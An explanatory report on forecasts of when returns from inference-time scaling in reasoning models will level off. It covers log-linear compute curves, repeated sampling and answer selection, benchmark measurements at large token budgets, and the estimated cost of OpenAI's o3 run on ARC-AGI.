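# Forecasts of when the gains from inference-time scaling will level off

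## What is being scaled, and what would count as levelling off?

Inference-time scaling means improving an AI model's results by using more computation each time it answers a question or carries out a task. It came to prominence in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a language model it had trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 did better both with more of this training and with more time to reason. Forecasters have since tried to estimate how long such gains can continue, and their estimates range from about a year to no foreseeable limit. Many of them are forecasting different things, so comparing their dates requires knowing what goes into a reasoning model.

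### Three places to spend computation

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers track this stage by pretraining loss, which falls as the predictions improve. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this loss measures how well the raw model compresses text and does not depend on the stage that follows. That stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are graded and training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely.

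Reasoning training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek described it in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company started with a pretrained model, gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and sampled 16 answers to each. A simple rule gave rewards for a correct final answer and a tidy format, regardless of the steps in between. To score each answer relative to the others for the same problem, the procedure subtracted the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the right answers get a weight of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The update then pushes the model towards the reasoning that led to right answers.

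During training, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Late in the run, the company doubled the maximum response length, and both accuracy and length jumped.

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained model does when working on a question or task. A user can use it to generate a longer chain of reasoning, make several attempts and pick the best, or search through partial solutions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) measures it by the number of tokens generated or reasoning paths explored.

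### Why training and inference are hard to separate

Models gain more from thinking for longer if they have been trained to reason. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, noted in a 2025 primer on reasoning models that the original GPT-4, which lacked this training, showed sharply diminishing returns when users prompted it for longer chains of thought.

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with an earlier Sonnet that Ord assumed to be its starting point. When both models used the same number of tokens, the reasoning model scored 6 percentage points higher on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Letting it write up to 30 times as much added another 28 points. The corresponding gains were 4 and 45 points on a mock version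 of AIME, and 9 and 15 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier split the gain about evenly between training and longer reasoning. They attributed to training whatever the reasoning model gained with its thinking mode switched off, but in that mode it still wrote about twice as much as the older model. Ord's comparison removes this difference in length, but it covers only one pair of models and doesn't show what a further round of reasoning training would add. The training also matters even if its direct gain is small, because only a model that had learned to use the extra length could gain the 28 points from longer reasoning.

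Reasoning training in turn uses a lot of inference, because a model has to generate its practice answers before anyone can grade them. Epoch AI calls reinforcement learning "inference-heavy" and assumes it uses only 5–20% of the chips' theoretical capacity, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. Anything that makes inference cheaper should therefore make reasoning training cheaper too.

### FLOP, orders of magnitude and the logarithmic axis

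Researchers count compute in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). Josh You of Epoch AI applied this rule in 2025 to Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. Its reinforcement learning stage generated roughly 460 million tokens, which gives 6 × 14 billion × 460 million, or about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The equivalent stage for DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. The largest training run among Epoch AI's key figures, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total, nearly three orders of magnitude more than DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning stage.

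Quantities this far apart do not fit on an ordinary chart, so researchers usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the amount by the same factor. The distance from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens is the same as the distance from 100,000 to a million. A straight line on such a chart has the formula

score = a + b × log10(compute)

For round numbers, log10 counts the zeros: log10(10) is 1 and log10(100) is 2. The constant b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. Take an invented model with a = 20 and b = 15, and measure compute in thousands of tokens per question:

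| Tokens per question | Score | Extra tokens for the last 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | – |
| 10,000 | 35 | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 65 | 900,000 |

These four points form a straight line on the logarithmic chart, so progress looks steady. On an ordinary axis, the same points would rise steeply and then look almost flat. This pattern is called log-linear returns, and it means that equal gains need ever larger additions of compute. Doubling the tokens adds about 4.5 points wherever the model starts, but each doubling takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before. Ord warned in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that readers who overlook the axis will be too impressed by the line.

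The line cannot stay straight forever, because no score can pass 100%. The full curve is usually S-shaped and nearly straight between scores of about 20% and 80%. Flattening near the top may only mean that few questions are left for the model to get wrong.

A better model might reach every score with a tenth of the compute, which moves the whole line left and, in the example, adds 15 points at any given compute budget. The slope might also get steeper. If b doubles to 30, climbing from 20 to 50 takes ten times the compute instead of a hundred. The curve may also have a higher ceiling. Ord regards a steeper slope or a higher ceiling as more substantial progress than a shift to the left, because a shift reduces the compute needed by a constant factor, but that compute still grows exponentially as scores rise.

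### Four claims about levelling off

People who say that reasoning models will soon level off may mean any of four things.

| Short name | Claim | Quantity that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Single-model plateau | A given model's score stops rising as it gets more compute | One model's score, plotted against compute per task |
| End of catch-up growth | Compute for reasoning training can no longer grow faster than total training compute | Yearly growth in the FLOP spent on reasoning training |
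| Gains not worth their cost | Further gains cost more than they are worth | The amount of compute that anyone would sensibly buy |
| Frontier slowdown | The best models improve more slowly over time | Capability gained per year |

A plateau is the region of a curve where more compute adds almost nothing, so identifying one requires a threshold for "almost nothing". *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, converts the gain from the last doubling of each model's token budget into points per tenfold increase, and treats anything under 1 point as weak remaining growth. By this convention, a model that gained 0.2 points in its final doubling (a rate of about 0.7) has reached a plateau, while one that gained 0.5 points (a rate of about 1.7) has not. The invented model in the table gains 15 points per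 tenfold increase, which is far above the threshold.

Diminishing returns and a plateau are different findings, and experiments have produced both. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. They kept improving over the whole range, although the gain per tenfold increase eventually shrank. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), most agents improved at first and then stalled or got worse. A curve can also flatten because a time limit or a cap on the number of steps stopped a model that would otherwise have kept improving.

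The end of catch-up growth is a slowdown in an input, the compute used for reasoning training, and does not directly determine scores. Suppose a company spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reasoning training. Multiplying the reasoning part by ten raises the total only from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase brings the total to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. From then on, reasoning training can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget, which Josh You put at roughly fourfold a year. Scores could still rise quickly, as Epoch AI acknowledged, if better data or algorithms had been producing most of the gains.

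Whether a gain is worth its cost depends on the task, the buyer and the date. A developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over every customer, whereas inference costs recur with each use, as Ord stressed in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). A common measure is the cost ratio, which divides the cost of the AI system's computation on a task by what a human would earn for doing it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates, very roughly, that the price of a fixed capability drops five- to tenfold a year, which lowers the cost ratio. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. If a person would charge $8,000, the AI system is more expensive at first but cheaper after a year. Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities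 of the smaller models responsible for much of it.

A frontier slowdown is measured over calendar time and across different models. One common measure is the time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes as how long humans take to complete software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose from 147 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to nearly 159 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a difference well outside the margins of error.

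Attributing such a rise to inference-time scaling is harder. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. But reinforcement learning, inference compute and the use of reasoning tokens all expanded within the same few months. Pretraining has since picked up as well. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The best models could therefore keep improving even if longer reasoning had stopped helping. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

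### One claim true, another false

Suppose the invented model's score stops rising at 50 once its budget reaches 100,000 tokens. A year later, its successor follows the same line up to a million tokens and stops at 65. Each model has a plateau, but the frontier has gained 15 points in a year. A customer may still decide that this gain isn't worth paying for ten times as many tokens per question. If the next successor reaches only 67, the frontier has slowed, whatever has happened to the price.

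McFadyen and colleagues found something close to the first part of this story when they tested six models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while the newer models generally kept improving at larger budgets. The test used only twelve problems, which is too few to measure how quickly the plateau moves to larger budgets in newer models, but enough to show that an old model's plateau is a poor guide to where its successors will level off.

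### Which forecasts address which claim

- Studies that give one model larger and larger token budgets address the single-model plateau.
- Estimates of when reasoning training will catch up with the rest of training address the end of catch-up growth.
- Estimates of how many points a further tenfold increase in reasoning training would buy address whether the gains are worth their cost, with the developer as the buyer.
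- Comparisons of an AI system's bill with a human's wage address the same question of cost for the user, at the prices of the day.
- Projections of falling prices and better hardware address how long that verdict on cost will last.
- Extrapolations of task length address the frontier slowdown, as do scenarios in which compute growth slackens or AI speeds up its own research.
- Predictions by company leaders need sorting one at a time: when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every company still spent little on reinforcement learning, the remark bore on catch-up growth, whereas a promise of ever more capable models bears on the frontier.

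## How quickly do returns fall when one model is given more compute?

This section covers whether the score of one fixed model levels off as the model gets more tokens or more attempts per task. Toby Ord set out the best-known sceptical argument in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1.

### Ord's argument about exponential cost

Ord's essay for Forethought begins with OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy on AIME against the compute it used at inference. The argument has four steps:

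1. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so returns are log-linear.
2. To keep the score rising steadily, compute therefore has to grow exponentially, and the money and energy it takes grow with it.
3. Exponentially rising cost is typical of brute force, which means repeating a basic method until something works. Computer scientists often take it as a sign that a problem is intractable, at least with the current approach.
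4. The straight line therefore can't show that o1 does better than brute force. For that, readers would need both curves on the same scale, and OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its compute axis.

The second step is simple arithmetic and holds wherever the line is straight. The third is weaker because, as Ord points out, refined methods can also need exponentially more compute. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, since otherwise it probably wouldn't have taken so long to develop. So the argument shows that this kind of progress takes a lot of compute and that the chart was weak evidence of a breakthrough, but not that the gains will level off.

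Ord uses alpha-beta pruning as an example of how a slope can get steeper. This technique lets game-playing programs skip lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. At best, it halves the exponent in the number of positions a program must examine. If every position offers 30 moves, looking four moves ahead without pruning means examining 30^4, or 810,000, positions. With pruning at its best, about the same number is enough to look eight moves ahead. The number of positions still grows exponentially with depth, but each tenfold increase in compute adds twice as much depth as it would without pruning.

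Human experts provided another benchmark for good scaling. On machine-learning research tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, human experts' scores rose more steeply with extra time than those of AI models from 2024. Ord wanted developers to plot each new model alongside its predecessor, brute force and humans, over overlapping ranges of compute, which OpenAI had not done when it presented o3's results on the ARC-AGI puzzles. In his talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026), Noam Brown also called for curves of performance against compute instead of single scores.

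The compute needed to gain another percentage point depends on how hard the remaining problems are, but Ord treats each point as the same amount of progress in his argument. Experiments with brute force show how much the difficulty of the remaining problems matters.

### How repeated attempts add up

Ord took the brute-force curves from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had language models make up to 10,000 separate attempts at each mathematics or programming problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with a single attempt to 56% with 250. For several other models, coverage plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis rose in nearly a straight line over several orders of magnitude.

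The arithmetic for a single problem is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.01), its chance of failing all k attempts is 0.99^k. It needs about 69 attempts for a 50% chance of success, 230 for 90%, and 459 for 99%. Every 69 attempts halve the remaining chance of failure, so returns on a single problem are quite good. Most of the improvement happens within a narrow range, with the chance of success rising from 10% to 90% between about 11 and 230 attempts.

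A benchmark mixes problems of very different difficulty. For example, a hypothetical benchmark could have five groups of problems of equal size. Each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10 chance of success in the easiest group, 1 in 100 in the next, and so on down to 1 in 100,000 in the hardest.

| Attempts per problem | Solved in the 1-in-10 group | Solved in the 1-in-1,000 group | Solved in the 1-in-100,000 group | Solved across all five groups |
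|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.01% | 15.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 0.1% | 34.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 54.7% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 74.5% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 92.6% |

From 10 attempts to 10,000, each tenfold increase adds about 20 points because the model starts to solve roughly one more group of problems. Each group has a steep S-shaped curve, but the average of these curves is nearly a straight line. Its slope depends on how many problems the benchmark has at each level of difficulty. If all the problems were equally hard, the score would rise in one abrupt climb.

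*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined attempts by the Pythia family of models at 128 competition mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k, as the formula predicts. The average over all problems followed a power law, which means that at large k the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. If b = 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the unsolved share. The paper proves that a power law appears only if the benchmark has enough problems on which the model's chance of success in one attempt, p, is close to zero. Specifically, the density of problems near p = 0 must be proportional to p^(b−1).

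At least for repeated attempts, Ord's exponential growth in compute thus arises because the problems left unsolved in a benchmark get harder and harder. On a single difficult problem, the chance of success stays near zero at first and then rises fairly quickly, although the user won't know in advance how much compute is needed before the rise begins. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, whereas the steps in a long chain of reasoning build on each other, so the straight line for o1 may have another cause.

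Brown and colleagues also found that models within the same family had curves with similar slopes, shifted left or right, which in Ord's terms is the less impressive kind of difference. More attempts don't help when a model's chance of success is zero or nearly zero. For example, none of the Pythia models solved a single problem from CodeContests, a programming benchmark, in 10,000 attempts.

### Picking out the correct answer

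Coverage is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is correct. The proof-checking language Lean can verify formal proofs, and test suites can check code, though less reliably. Elsewhere, a system has to choose an answer some other way, such as by taking the most common one or the one that another model rates highest. Brown and colleagues tried such methods on the MATH competition problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while accuracy with the selection method that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

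Voting stalls because it settles on the model's most common answer, as Bay and Yearick show in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026). Suppose a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. With a thousand attempts, at least one is almost certain to be right. But the vote almost always goes to the wrong answer, so the extra compute makes the final answer less likely to be correct than with a single attempt.

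Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and voting on published records of a small Llama model's attempts at 500 MATH problems. With 256 attempts per problem, coverage reached 88%, while voting levelled off at about 45% after about 64 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a larger Llama model reached 100% coverage but only 87% with voting. Both models are weak by the standards of 2026. A stronger model would score higher, but voting would still converge on whichever answer it gives most often.

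Automatic checks also have flaws. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. The tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

When a checker accepts some wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right falls as correct answers get rarer. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer along with 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts wouldn't change that percentage, but a better checker would raise it. Better checkers may be possible, because when Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to correct GSM8K answers, they judged more than 90% of them to be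 sound, even on problems the model rarely solved.

### Measured curves at millions of tokens

Evaluators now give AI agents far larger budgets than was typical a few years ago. In recent tests on computer-security tasks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security firm Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports the same log-linear pattern, with each doubling of the token budget raising the success rate by about the same amount. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Raising that limit a hundredfold would increase the average cost to about $1,000 if token use rose in proportion and prices stayed the same.

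AISI also describes cost per success, a measure from Irregular that suggests when to stop increasing the budget. It is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It starts high because small budgets produce few successes, then falls as the budget grows. Eventually it rises again as more of the extra tokens go to runs that have already made an unrecoverable mistake. Spending beyond the point where cost per success is lowest may still raise the score, but each success costs more on average.

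McFadyen and colleagues extended this work to other fields. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 the same tools and let them submit answers repeatedly. When a model's working context filled up, it wrote a summary and continued. The table shows the models' average gains when their budgets exceeded each benchmark's usual limit. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget it took, which puts the gains on a common scale.

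| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
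| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

On the common scale, TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points is larger than it first appears, because the budget grew by only about 40%. All six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger produced almost no gain. The averages also hide large differences between models, particularly on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

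For computer security, McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's earlier data. All ten models tested on short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. Five models attempted a much longer simulated attack on a company network, and three of them were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Most of the plateaus on these tasks therefore lie beyond the budgets tested.

All these comparisons keep the tasks fixed while the compute budget grows. Compute use can also grow because agents take on bigger tasks, and Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* focuses on this distinction. An agent that works on a week-long project will use more tokens than one that fixes a small bug, even if giving either task more compute wouldn't improve the result.

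### Do newer models make better use of extra compute?

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is more pessimistic. It was written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though the views are the author's own. Ruiloba Portilla collected public results for four benchmarks, including AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, grouped them by the number of tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. For models released in each half-year covered, this average stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could generally use more before their scores levelled off. There was no consistent trend in how steeply scores rose with tokens.

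However, these curves connect results from different models. A model that uses very many tokens may do so because it reasons inefficiently, so its low score is weak evidence of how the best model would perform with the same budget. The analysis also excludes repeated attempts, so any plateau it shows applies only to a single run through the benchmark.

Ruiloba Portilla does compare the same models at different levels of effort in one case, using two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger was trained with about nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much as the smaller model's for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, an agent benchmark, the smaller model gained more. A plausible explanation is that the larger model already did well on the easier tasks and had less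 left to gain.

McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at the same budgets, so they could compare slopes more directly. They measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in budget once it had begun to solve tasks, then compared this with its release date. Six models make 15 pairs. The reported correlations imply that the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of these pairs on each of FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 9 on SWE-Bench Pro, 8 on Humanity's Last Exam and 7 on HealthBench. Among the ten models that attempted the hacking challenges, newer ones almost always had steeper curves.

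The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. The steepening appears on tasks where a model can use tools, run code and respond to the results, while Ruiloba Portilla's main benchmarks consist of questions and answers. Neither study found a clear trend on Humanity's Last Exam, the only benchmark for which both examined slopes.

A steeper slope is the kind of progress Ord hoped to see, and the model families of 2024 had not shown it in repeated sampling. Some of the steepening may come from the curve's S shape. A model that has barely begun to solve a benchmark is still on the flat, lower part, while a better model has reached the steep middle. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained mainly by solving tasks that older ones could not, and by solving them more reliably, which means that p in the formula for repeated attempts rose on the hard problems. Savings in tokens per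 solved task were less consistent.

### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

McFadyen and colleagues' curves cannot fall, because a run keeps its credit after submitting a correct answer, whatever it submits later. For models that received no feedback, the researchers also scored only the first or only the last submission. Scores dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it.

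Agents with tools can also get worse with more compute, as some did in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. The difficulty is the same as with voting, in that a longer run may contain the right answer without ending on it. A small pilot suggested that a language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the submissions.

### What makes a curve go flat

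Sometimes gains stop because the model has reached the highest score it can get on the benchmark. Llama-3-70B-Instruct eventually solved 127 of the 128 problems in Brown and colleagues' GSM8K sample, and the official answer to the remaining problem was wrong, so better reasoning could not have raised the score.

In other cases, the test procedure flattens the curve. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a second model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and every run on HealthBench ended this way, before the model had used up its tokens. The long flat stretch on HealthBench therefore largely represents tokens that the models never used. It shows that the models had run out of new answers under these conditions, but not that 10 million tokens of fresh thinking would have been useless.

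Changing the procedure can also move a plateau. When models learned after each submission whether it was correct, resubmitting added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.3 points without this feedback. Claude Opus 4, which had levelled off on that benchmark without feedback, was still improving at the 5-million-token limit with it. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback made no statistically significant difference. The practical value of this feedback is limited because someone with a new problem usually has no answer key.

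Splitting the token budget across several runs raised success rates considerably on some benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The success rate rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they treated scores above the median as successes, and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. Starting afresh can therefore bring considerable gains even when extending a single run does not, provided someone can recognise the best result. On FrontierMath, the average hardly changed, and the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

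When one model stops improving but others keep improving on the same tasks with the same tools and budgets, as newer models did on FrontierMath, the most likely cause is the model itself. The height of the plateau also matters. In the simulated network attack, both the oldest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, stopped improving before 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 probably stopped because it had reached the limit of its abilities, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed a large share of the attack.

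### Predicting the curve beyond the tested budget

Forecasting a plateau means extending a curve past the largest budget tested, where results depend on the problems for which the data are least informative. At large numbers of attempts, coverage depends almost entirely on the hardest problems, according to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). Knowing whether a model solves an easier problem 25% or 75% of the time barely improves the forecast. The paper therefore recommends spending most of the sampling budget on the hardest problems.

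Singh and Singh, in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), proved a more basic limit on forecasts made from a fixed number of attempts per problem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. A problem with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt will yield no correct answer 98% of the time, so it looks almost exactly like an impossible one. But with 1,000 attempts, the model would have a 63% chance of solving that problem and no chance of solving the impossible one. Testing more problems in the same way doesn't remove the ambiguity. In general, the forecaster needs either more attempts per problem or assumptions about how difficulty is distributed.

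Singh and Singh used four sets of results from *Large Language Monkeys* to work out which failure rates at 1,000 attempts would be consistent with what an evaluator could learn from 16 attempts per problem. The highest possible rate was 1.5 times the lowest in the best case and more than 2,600 times in the worst. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to about 3% on the MATH problems and to practically nothing on GSM8K, so a moderately larger test can sometimes give a precise estimate of the failure rate.

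The proof covers repeated attempts, but token budgets pose a similar problem. A task still unsolved at the limit may need twice as many tokens, or the model may be unable to solve it with any number. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures.

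## What does OpenAI's o3 run on ARC-AGI show about cost?

The best-known example of raising a score with more inference compute is the December 2024 test of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. The model did far better than its predecessors on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that AI systems had long failed to solve, but its best result cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. A month later, Toby Ord estimated that it would take about five years for the cost of reaching the same score to fall to that of human labour. His forecast is about the price of a fixed capability, which is the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given score. It therefore helps in judging whether gains are worth their cost, but not how high scores can go.

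### The puzzles and the two settings

The researcher François Chollet devised ARC-AGI to test whether a system can handle tasks unlike any it has encountered. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) describes a puzzle that o3 failed, in which the solver has to draw a line between the single blue squares and turn every rectangle the line crosses blue. Most people find such puzzles easy, but GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, scored only 5%.

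ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested o3 on 100 unpublished "semi-private" tasks. At OpenAI's direction, it used two settings, with 6 or 1,024 attempts at each task. The scores, token totals and times below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and the other two rows are calculated by division.

| | 6 attempts per task | 1,024 attempts per task |
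|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens, all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per attempt | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
| Minutes per task | 1.3 | 13.8 |

The larger run used about 172 times as much compute, a little over two tenfold increases (log10(172) ≈ 2.24). The score rose by 11.8 points, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. On a further 400 public tasks, the score rose from 82.8% to 91.5% while the number of tokens grew 86-fold, or 4.5 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

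These rates come from the upper part of the curve, where few puzzles are left to solve. The larger run nearly halved the share of unsolved puzzles, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Two points are also too few to determine the curve's shape. A straight line through them would reach 100% with about 230 times more compute, while a power law would still leave about 6% of the puzzles unsolved at that budget. ARC Prize has more data points for later models, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that a model's results typically flatten out as it thinks for longer.

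The attempts were the same length at both settings, so the extra compute went to more attempts rather than longer reasoning in each one. The run therefore resembles the repeated-sampling experiments and shares their difficulty of choosing a final answer. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged which were promising, but OpenAI had not explained how the system worked.

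### Three prices for the same tokens

OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it, so every cost estimate is the token count multiplied by another model's price per token. The table lists the three estimates. The price per token in the first two rows is ARC Prize's bill for the public tasks divided by the number of tokens.

| Date of estimate | Pricing assumption | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 attempts | Cost per task, 1,024 attempts |
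|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Provisional price | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,000 |
| March–April 2025 | Price of o1-pro | about $600 | about $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | Price of o3-pro | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize at first withheld the cost of the larger run and said only that it used 172 times as much compute as the smaller one. Multiplying the smaller run's cost of $20 per task by 172 gives $3,440, which commentators generally rounded to $3,000. The same calculation at o1-pro's price gives about $34,000 per task.

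After the estimated cost jumped in spring 2025, Ord (2025) wrote in a thread on X that many people had dismissed the high cost because prices would soon come down, but that the price had instead gone up tenfold. The run itself had not changed. The estimate rose because ARC Prize replaced its provisional price with what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, an expensive version of the older o1, which was ten times as much. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported that ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop considered o1-pro the closer comparison because of the amount of inference compute o3 had used. Once OpenAI was selling o3-pro, ARC Prize switched to that model's price, and most of the increase disappeared.

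The December 2025 figures are the best supported because they use a real price for a model of the same generation. ARC Prize seems not to have updated one row on its page, which still lists $66,772, or $167 per task, for the 400 public tasks at the smaller setting. That figure is consistent with o1-pro's price. At $80 per million tokens, the total would be about $8,900, or $22 per task.

Even $4,560 may be too high. In June 2025, ARC Prize tested o3-pro on a harder set of puzzles. It cost $7.55 per task, nine times as much as o3, and scored slightly lower. If customers pay this premium for extra computation behind each visible token, applying it to a token total that already includes all 1,024 attempts counts some of the computation twice. The list price also includes OpenAI's margin, so its cost was probably lower.

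ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task to solve the same kind of puzzle, so o3 cost about 5 times as much as a person in the smaller run and about 900 times as much in the larger one. Going from 6 attempts to 1,024 added about $453,000 and solved about 12 more tasks, or roughly $38,000 for each additional one. Ord calculated that o3 wrote about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly as many as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains. Ord's ten-year-old could solve the same problems in about four minutes.

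### What the run leaves open

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. The test puzzles were different, but practice on the format presumably helped. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize published results for a version without this training, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the 87.5% score came from it.

The test also can't settle how much better o3 was than o1 for the same money, because the comparison depends heavily on a price that ARC Prize had to guess. In the Forethought essay, Ord noted that even the cheaper o3 setting used more than ten times as much compute as o1's cheapest, and the expensive one more than a thousand times as much. On the original chart, the o3 results still seemed to lie above the trend for o1. At o1-pro's price they lay barely above it, and Ord became less impressed. The later switch to o3-pro's price moves them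 most of the way back. Ord was more impressed by o3-mini, a small model that clearly beat the trend with about a thousandth of the compute.

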